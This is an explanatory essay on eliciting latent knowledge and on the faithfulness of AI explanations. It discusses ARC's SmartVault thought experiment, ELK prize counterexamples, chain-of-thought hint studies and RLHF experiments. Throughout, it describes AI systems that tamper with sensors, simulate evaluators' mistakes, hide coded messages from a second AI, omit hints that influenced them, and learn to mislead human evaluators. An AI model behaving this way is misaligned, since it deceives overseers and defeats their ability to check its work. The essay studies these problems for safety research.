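# Why AI systems can produce results their designers cannot explain, and the risks of unexplained drug and policy proposals

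## Why training does not reward honest explanation

Developers train a machine-learning model by scoring its outputs against something they can observe or judge, then adjusting its internal numbers to improve the score. A model that predicts how patients respond to a drug can improve this way because the patients' actual responses are eventually recorded. An explanation of the prediction is much harder to score. Nobody has a record of the model's actual reasons, so developers can grade an explanation only on whether it fits what they already know and whether it convinces them. As a result, a merely plausible explanation can earn the same grade as a faithful one, meaning one that matches what actually produced the output.

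In 2020, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, described the general form of this problem. He used the term "inaccessible information" for information that a model may know but that people can neither check nor obtain by training the model on what they can check.

### What training can reach

Christiano's standard example is a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Developers can score its predictions against what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, but it never has to put that representation into words. If it did, developers could not check its description of her thoughts in the same way.

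In Christiano's account, information can become accessible in two ways. The first is direct checking, where someone can test a claim at least once during training, using other accessible information. The second is transfer, where the simplest model that supplies some checkable information also supplies other information without additional machinery. For example, an accurate physical simulation that predicts tomorrow will also predict next month if it runs for longer. Information is accessible if it can be reached by these two routes, applied repeatedly, and is otherwise inaccessible. Christiano did not trust transfer much. He was unsure whether long-range forecasts would count as accessible, and he expected transfer to fail for Alice's thoughts because the model would need additional machinery to turn its internal representation into a description. A successful transfer also looks exactly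 like a failed one until somebody can check the result.

He then compared three policies that a trained model might follow. M reports only checkable facts, such as what Alice will say. M* does everything M does and also honestly explains what Alice is thinking. BAD gives whatever answer will score best. Developers who want M* can easily rule out M, which gives no account of Alice's thoughts, by requiring correct answers to the checkable questions and consistent, plausible answers to the rest.

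BAD meets that requirement too. Let L(x, y) be the loss that the developers assign to answer y on question x. For each x, BAD computes the y that minimizes L(x, y). The developers calculate L from things they can check, so "which answer will score best?" is an accessible question, and M already has the machinery to answer it. BAD therefore only has to substitute one question for another, while M* needs extra machinery to translate its knowledge into words. A weak model would do BAD's job poorly because it would misjudge what its trainers accept. Christiano argued that by about human level, BAD should score at least as well as M*. On this reasoning, the problem gets worse as models improve.

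Christiano compares relying on accessible information alone to running a company entirely on tests of easily measured quantities. The company would erode everything it could not measure, such as the maintainability of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

### The SmartVault

A year and a half later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), usually shortened to ELK, turned the idea into a thought experiment precise enough to debate. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not state.

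The setting is a vault that guards a diamond, with a camera and many locks, motors and other machines that only an AI can operate well. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People rate the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the sequence of actions with the best rating. The raters cannot understand the actions, but they can see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end of the predicted footage.

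Some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing an untouched room. The predicted footage from these sequences looks excellent. But to predict this footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering, meaning roughly that some feature of its computation tracks the tampering and that this tracking makes the predictions accurate.

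So the developers attach a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell for certain what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in hard cases.

Two different reporters would pass this training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes them by assuming that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones before it. The predictor's net might have one variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The **direct translator** finds the diamond by going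 through the predictor's variables, then gives the matching value of the human's variable. The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude on seeing them. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If the diamond is gone but people cannot detect the tampering, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

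### The same problem with a drug

Suppose a predictor uses a molecule, a dosing schedule and patients' early records to predict the records that a two-year trial would produce. A reporter answers questions about what the drug does in the body. The numbers that follow are invented.

The developers train the reporter on 1,000 questions, all labeled correctly by medical assessors. Both possible reporters would score 100%. More training on these questions cannot separate them, so accidents of the training process determine which one the developers get. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared that outcome to a coin flip.

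Now suppose that 20 of the labels are wrong for the same reason. A few drugs injure the liver but also suppress the enzyme that the standard blood test measures, so the assessors see normal tests and write "no liver injury". The direct translator loses marks in these 20 cases because it answers "liver injury", while the human simulator gets the marks by repeating the assessors' mistake.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
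|---|---|---|
| Score with 1,000 correct labels | 100% | 100% |
| Score with 20 predictably wrong labels | 98% | 100% |
| Later use: 10 drugs in 200 damage the heart after ten years, with no sign in the trial records | flags all 10 | flags none |

The third row assumes that the predictor has detected the danger, perhaps because the same chemical property also affects something in the two-year records. The assessors cannot label such cases during training, so no score depended on them. Searching for a good drug increases the risk. Suppose the property that damages the heart also strengthens the drug's effect in its first year. Developers who choose the five most effective candidates that the reporter passes could then choose five harmful drugs, although only one in twenty of the original candidates was harmful.

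The human simulator gains a lasting advantage from the 20 errors only because they follow a pattern. If assessors had ticked the wrong box 20 times at random, a model of their beliefs would not predict such slips on new questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues in his essay "AGI Ruin" that human raters' errors mostly do follow patterns. These patterns are regular and can be described compactly, so the best predictor of raters' answers is one that has learned their errors.

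Even the direct translator would explain less than a pharmacologist might want. Christiano and colleagues ask only plain questions with unambiguous answers, and they do not ask the AI to teach people new concepts. They imagine an AI that attributes influenza to viruses while its overseers believe in miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. An honest reporter in their sense need not explain viruses, but it should say that miasma was present if ten guests fell ill after a party in the usual way, and should not say so if somebody poisoned them. For a drug, such a reporter would give a trustworthy warning about the heart without explaining why the drug does what it does in the body.

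### Can better teachers break the tie?

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests training methods through a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world in which it yields a dishonest reporter. One such world defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The paper adopts this strict standard out of concern that a method that works only for systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another.

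Labels from people who know more would only partly solve this problem. A human operator could deliberately tamper with the vault in ways that fool other humans, then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But people can understand the operator's tricks, so a reporter that simulates an exceptionally thorough human, one who checks for every trick a person could devise, would score perfectly. It would still miss any tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

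AI assistants could extend human understanding, and the authors assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work and are honest. They object that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process resembling science. For example, they think it very plausible that a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does would take much more compute to train than a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor. If so, there will be a stage at which the predictor has knowledge that humans, even with AI assistants, do not yet have enough compute to acquire.

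A more speculative proposal is to search for the model of the world that predicts best, expressed in a form people can use, and have people adopt it. The objection is that the best model may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people could then label only the footage itself. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this an ontology mismatch, and much of its authors' later work concerns it.

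### Is honesty simpler to compute?

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers might add a term to the score that favours the honest one for some other reason. The natural candidate is simplicity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of human belief, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. Training could then minimise

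error rate + λ × C,

where C measures the reporter's complexity and λ sets how heavily complexity counts.

In the drug example, suppose λC is 0.05 for the human simulator and 0.02 for the direct translator. With 20 wrong labels in 1,000, the translator's total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, against 0.05 for the simulator, so training favors the honest translator despite the bad labels. If the predictor becomes larger and stranger, the translator's dictionary grows. If this raises the translator's λC to 0.04, its total becomes 0.06 and training favors the simulator. If the translator's λC rises above 0.05, training favors the simulator even when every label is correct.

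This is essentially the breaker's reply. The simulator's complexity is fixed because it depends only on the human model, but the dictionary's grows with the gap between the human's concepts and the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on that gap. An advantage for honesty measured on a small model may therefore disappear on a large one, though their argument does not establish that honesty is the more complex option in any existing system.

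Penalising computation time works somewhat better. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look the answer up, while the simulator must work out what a human would conclude from the footage. The breaker's counterexample requires a world where simulating that human reasoning takes little computation on all the training questions. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this counterexample weaker than the others and leaves open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could rule it out.

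An honest policy has to choose which of many true things to say, how precisely, and with which caveats, and to choose well it needs a fair idea of what the listener wants. The difference in work between honest and dishonest policies is therefore smaller than it seems. This weakens a related objection people often raise to Christiano's BAD, that a policy that works out the truth and then decides what to say must do more work than one that simply tells the truth.

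Another idea is to penalise reporters that answer only at the end of the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates whether a theft happens before it calculates the footage, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner than one that reports what a human would believe after seeing the footage. This fails if the robber tampers with the camera first and decides afterwards whether to take the diamond. What the human will believe is then determined before the diamond's fate is, so the penalty favours the reporter that gives the human's belief.

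### Do consistency checks help?

Someone who cannot verify any individual answer may still notice inconsistencies among a thousand of them. Christiano and colleagues work through a numerical example.

Robbers will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, which it does in 1% of cases. In another 1%, the vault tampers with the camera so that everything looks fine. One harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, is a step towards the tampering. After that action, the predictor estimates a 49% chance of tampering. A human who notices the action does not understand its significance and still estimates 1%.

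After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human simulator treats tampering and real protection as equally good explanations of a safe-looking diamond, so it reports each of them 25% of the time. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, real protection 1%, and both 0.5%, as expected for independent events. A checker could penalise the simulator for its negative correlation without knowing the truth in any individual case.

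The breaker answers with a reporter that estimates which correlations a checker will find suspicious and adjusts its stories to remove them. If this took more computation than honesty, the check would succeed. But the dishonest reporter might use a stand-in for the predictor that is only twice the size of the human model, while the real predictor is a trillion times larger. Faking consistency would then take very little computation by comparison. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this argument as far from watertight and says that some consistency check may well give honesty a large advantage. Consistency is among the defences the paper leaves most open.

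If they were given a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails in a new situation will most likely do so by repeating what a human would have said, so one report of tampering deserves more weight than a majority reporting none.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it overcame all the counterexamples ARC had published so far. About 90% of the submissions fell into the main families of proposals, and ARC had a counterexample for each family.

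| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage |
| Penalise a reporter if another model could use its workings to predict human behaviour | A scrambled human simulator gives the same answers and is useless to the other model |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
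| Require that small changes in the world change the answers only a little | The predictor may store the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large meaning |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter may read | Working out what a human will believe can take less reading than working out what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The most compact summary may keep what a human would believe and drop the rest |
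| Train a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors | The predictor may take up a new way of predicting, for which a simulator is cheaper to add than a translator |

The most common idea among the prize-winning entries was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. Honest answers carry real information about the world, which a second model could use. However, the reporter could also pass that information in a hidden code. Entrants blocked the simple ways of doing this, such as varying the wording, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then had to suppose that a reporter could encode its message in the choice of an entire plausible world. ARC called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption. The counterexample to compression has a similar weakness, and ARC states that it is unclear whether any system could compute it. The contest narrowed the range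 of cases in which training would favor a dishonest reporter, but it did not fully rule them out.

According to ARC, machine-learning researchers commonly believe that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so. The last row of the table gives a counterexample, in which the predictor changes its methods. The predictor may at first rely very little on its new method, but an honest reporter immediately needs a complete translator for it, while a human simulator is already available. The likely result is a reporter that is honest about knowledge the predictor holds in its old form and simulates a human for the rest.

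ARC was hopeful at the time. Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Theory in 2025 and 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result. It restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what affects what, along with what an agent observes, what it decides and what its training rewards. The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people treat as the same in ordinary speech. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the agent's own best guess, so an honest agent can be wrong. A best guess is a value of the variable in question that the agent's model of the world makes at least as probable as any other, given what the agent has observed.

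They then define the training score so that the agent earns 1 if its answer is the value the evaluator considers most probable, and 0 otherwise. From this they prove two theorems. First, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally across the training conditions is dishonest. Such an agent is an "evaluation simulator", their more general version of the human simulator. The 20 wrong liver labels are an example of this case. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce the simulator. Their example is a model that learns from a human engineer to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the engineer's labels are right, they do not determine whether the model has learned to predict "correct" or "what the engineer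 would say". The two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see.

The theorem about errors applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. Real training produces approximately optimal agents, and for them another pressure, such as the complexity term above, could outweigh a 2% loss. The theorem about perfect feedback proves that dishonesty is possible but does not establish how likely it is. It covers methods that select on behaviour alone, so it does not apply to a method that examines a model's internal computation or prefers one kind of reporter on other grounds. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the humans share a list of variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch, and they offer no solution of their own.

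*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) returns to consistency as a safeguard. It proposes a system that assigns probabilities to written statements and distinguishes between a claim being true and someone having said it, which a human simulator in effect confuses. The system writes out its reasons as further statements, each with a probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. A rationale that does not support its conclusion should then produce such a contradiction. The paper acknowledges that internal representations that are never put into words could hold beliefs the system cannot state. This is the same problem as in the SmartVault, and the older question of whether a reporter can easily fake consistency also applies to this scheme. Friedl and colleagues note that their results extend to systems that only answer questions and pursue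 no aims of their own.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a different approach. The model learns from judgments of varying quality, each marked with how good the evaluator was, and in use it receives the marker for an ideal evaluator. Several entrants to the 2022 prize had suggested something similar. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simplest way to fit such data is to model the process that actually produced the judgments, and that such a model has no reliable behaviour when given a marker for a quality of evaluator that the process never included. The method could still help when the evaluator specified in use is only somewhat better than the best one in training.

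ARC has moved away from designing scores for reporters. In 2021, its researchers were most excited about looking for the *reason* a reporter's answers are consistent, though they admitted this approach was vague. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own structure is, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for consistent stories. Telling these apart requires a mathematical notion of an explanation for a network's behaviour. A later ARC paper on formalising the "presumption of independence" addressed this problem, which ARC described at the time as central to its approach to ELK. ARC's current programme centres on what *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the matching sampling principle. People usually learn how a network behaves on average by running it on many sampled inputs. ARC wants methods that work out the answer from the network's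 internal structure and do at least as well for the same effort.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since he first worked there in 2022. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest uses networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so hold no knowledge to elicit. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, found that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. The theory establishes only that these failures can occur, but others have run experiments on real language models that give evidence of how often they do.

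### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this would matter less if people could judge a proposal on its merits and ignore whatever explanation came with it. There is a long-running dispute about whether they can.

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" argues that people cannot work out all the effects of a sufficiently powerful system's plan by inspecting it. The system considers options that people would not think of, and its outputs affect a world that people only partly understand. Its plans are useful because they draw on knowledge that users lack, but without that knowledge users cannot trace the results. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on regularities of nature unknown to them. He concludes that if people can foresee all the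 effects of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that field. He adds that a capable system could choose its outputs to mislead the people inspecting them.

Christiano and Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, think that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, most people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved, and a reader can follow a proof that took its author years. Software can now check a formal proof line by line, whether or not anyone understands it. AI assistants may also help evaluators, through methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, by breaking a judgment into parts small enough for a person to assess directly.

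The two sides agree in part, because Christiano does not claim that assisted evaluation is sufficient. In 2020 he thought it implausible that debate and similar methods could solve the problem on their own, since some inaccessible knowledge would never come up in them. The ELK paper then assumed that such assistance works as intended, and still found the difficulties he considered most severe. The two sides disagree mainly about how far people can rely on evaluation before it fails, and whether AI systems short of that point can do enough useful work, including work on this problem.

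Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when evaluating a proposal means reading it and trying to foresee its consequences. It is weaker when people can try the proposal on a small scale, watch what happens and stop. He grants in his essay that science normally proceeds this way, but he expects disaster from AI because the decisive attempt would allow no second try. Most drugs do allow a second try, and researchers can find out whether patients recover without knowing why a molecule works.

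But a trial can detect only effects that appear before it ends. In the invented case above, an AI might propose the molecule in an afternoon, while direct evidence of its effect on the heart would take ten years to collect. Evaluating that effect is therefore much harder than proposing the molecule, and a human simulator would leave out the only early warning available.

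## Do language models report their real reasons?

A user can ask a language model for its reasons directly, whereas the drug predictor in the invented case needed an added reporter to answer questions. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer. A model produces all of this text as it produces any other, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. This process does not guarantee that the text matches what led to the answer. To check, researchers need evidence other than the model's own description. Some trace the computation inside the model, while others plant an influence in the question and check whether the text mentions it.

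### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Features are usually inactive and often correspond to something a person can name. For a given question, the researchers graphed the features that contributed most to the answer and how they influenced one another.

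The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit. It runs from a feature for a number ending in 9, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

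The researchers then asked the model for the sum again and asked, in the same conversation, how it had got the result. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before.

This explanation correctly shows why 36 and 59 make 95, but it does not describe what the model computed, and a reader cannot discover this by checking the sum. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums and to do them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to do them because training adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right, which did not require a procedure like a person's.

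The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original model. One test used the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the model's output. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The study shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but it does not measure how often this happens.

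Researchers at MIT have also found that language models add in an unfamiliar way. According to IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, the models the researchers studied represent numbers as points on helices in a space with thousands of dimensions, and rotate the helices to compute the sum.

### Are these texts explanations at all?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) had argued a year earlier that people should expect such mismatches. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A genuine explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's internal numbers or the activity that produced the first answer, so a model that cannot draw on any of these while it writes cannot give one. Sarkar calls the resulting text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it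 seems to describe. He argues that requesting the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer but still does not connect the explanation to the mechanism.

Sarkar's argument depends on whether the model really lacks access to the internal activity behind its answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which "attention" layers carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An explanation written in the same conversation could therefore draw on some of that activity. This makes a faithful explanation possible in principle, but not necessarily likely. In the addition study, the model had this kind of access and still described the school method.

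He is concerned about false confidence. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. This reply made ChatGPT's original answer more convincing without independently checking it.

Sarkar argues that a model's arguments for and against its own output can still help a user think, provided the interface states that they do not explain the model's behaviour. He also argues that users mostly need help judging the output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and has little use for a description of the network that wrote it. The same is true of a drug if chemists can test its suggested mechanism of action, the biochemical process by which the drug has its effect. It is less true when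 nobody can yet check the proposal, because the model's actual reasons would then be valuable evidence of whether it relied on the chemistry or on an accidental pattern in its data.

Many researchers treat the chain of thought as if it gave a model's real reasons. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed 1,000 papers on the technique and found that about a quarter presented it as a way to interpret a model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 (38%) did so. There is more reason to trust a chain of thought than an explanation written afterwards, because it comes before the answer and the model takes it as input when producing the answer, but it could still leave out whatever determined that answer.

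### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the researchers counted the hint as used and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

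Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched its answer to the option named in a written hint. Another language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint mattered more than the model's size, which made little difference. Two models that each have 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

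| What the hint told the model | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

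The models were least likely to mention the hints that resemble ordinary conversation. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis in a question gives the model much the same kind of hint as the professor's opinion, and may then read the model's argument for that diagnosis as independent support.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost double the 39% in the earlier study. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that his judge accepted a wider range of wording as acknowledgment. Classifying the same 10,276 cases by searching for key phrases first and sending only the unclear cases to judges raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the method, so none of them is a fixed property of a model. The finding that models omit hints is more secure, because even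 the best model in the main analysis did so in a tenth of cases.

Some of these omissions may be accurate because the hint did not influence the answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model might change its answer on a second attempt for unrelated reasons. One in three random changes would land on the hinted option.

Most users read the final answer and skip the reasoning. A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. A word search misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" or "pattern"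 even when they have nothing to do with the hint, but the gap is too large for these errors to explain easily. Young hypothesizes that training rewards correct final answers and gives the model no reason to mention the hint in them. Outsiders often cannot repeat this comparison on the newest commercial models, because their makers release only a summary of the reasoning.

All of these hints were misleading, so the results may overstate how often models usually disclose what influenced them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, a model is least likely to report an influence that improves its answer, which is the kind that people trying to learn from a successful drug proposal would want to know about.

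Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

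### Reasoning that has to be written down

The hints in these experiments are easy to use, because a model can take in "the answer is A" as it reads the question, without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that this is a large part of why models often don't mention the hints. METR sees a chain of thought as closer to scratch paper than to a story about the model's reasoning, and thinks people should test it on problems that a model has to work through in writing.

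A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and the result of the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text. A short calculation can take place entirely within the layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it works out that the state is Texas without writing that step, and then answers Austin.

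METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment using difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers that are hard to guess. METR kept the problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then added a clue to the answer. If the model now succeeded, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One was an email exchange that contained a brainteaser and said the problem's answer was the brainteaser's solution plus 4. For each clue, METR also estimated the probability the model gave to the right answer when it could not write any reasoning. If that probability was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

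In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used a clue. This detector identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It worked almost as well on easy clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention.

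These results depend on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR accepted a chain of thought if it either showed every major step or mentioned the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7. This passes because the calculation is visible, although its stated origin is false. Under a strict definition, which requires mentioning the clue, models were not reliable even on complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than they would in normal use, although the results held up when METR prompted models to conceal their reasoning.

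METR therefore disagrees with Anthropic less than the title of its reply suggests. When it reran an earlier Anthropic hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got the same result within the margin of error. The two groups differ about how much the omissions matter. Someone watching for misconduct needs enough information to raise an alarm, and the visible steps may provide it even if the model misstates where they came from. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation needs to know where it came from. The written steps could also leave out the most important part of the reasoning, because a model that has learned to recognise a promising molecule in a single pass, as it recognises that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5, can do so without writing down what it recognised.

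Later work supports the distinction between easy and hard hints. Arav Dhoot repeated a related experiment by Emmons and colleagues, using 11 models from six families. The models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, but the rate of unacknowledged use was close to the baseline for hints that required computation. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) added a second requirement, that the reasoning should set out the factors that matter. A model that mentions a planted hint but omits other factors can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor.

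### Training on human approval

The experiments described so far examine finished models. In others, researchers changed what training rewards and observed the effect on the models' explanations. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters make regular errors, the first model can earn higher ratings by producing outputs that fit those errors, as the human simulator did with the 20 wrong liver labels.

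Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each case. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Each evaluator saw a question only once and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

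The researchers tried two training scores for the reading task. One was designed to match the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they scored programs on whether they passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

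| Task and training score | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on judges of similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, score based on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, score based on two easy tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct hardly rose. In the first row, the evaluators' final error rate on a choice between two answers was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

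The evaluators' comments help explain the change. On the reading task, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. After training, the models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but still failed on inputs the evaluators did not try. The researchers had not designed the training to produce misleading outputs, whereas earlier experiments had deliberately induced deception. They report that a detector based on a model's internal activity, which was nearly perfect in one of those earlier experiments, did no better than chance in theirs.

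The models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. More time would probably have lowered the error rates, but it would not have removed the incentive. The models need not have "known" that their answers were wrong, because training would favour a more persuasive style whether or not any part of the model represented the truth. When a ministry or hospital asks a model for a written recommendation, a persuasive rationale may therefore reflect training on approval and is weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

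### Training on correct answers

When someone can check the final answer, developers can reward a model only for correctness, not for human approval. This removes the model's incentive to persuade people, but it does not encourage clear reasoning.

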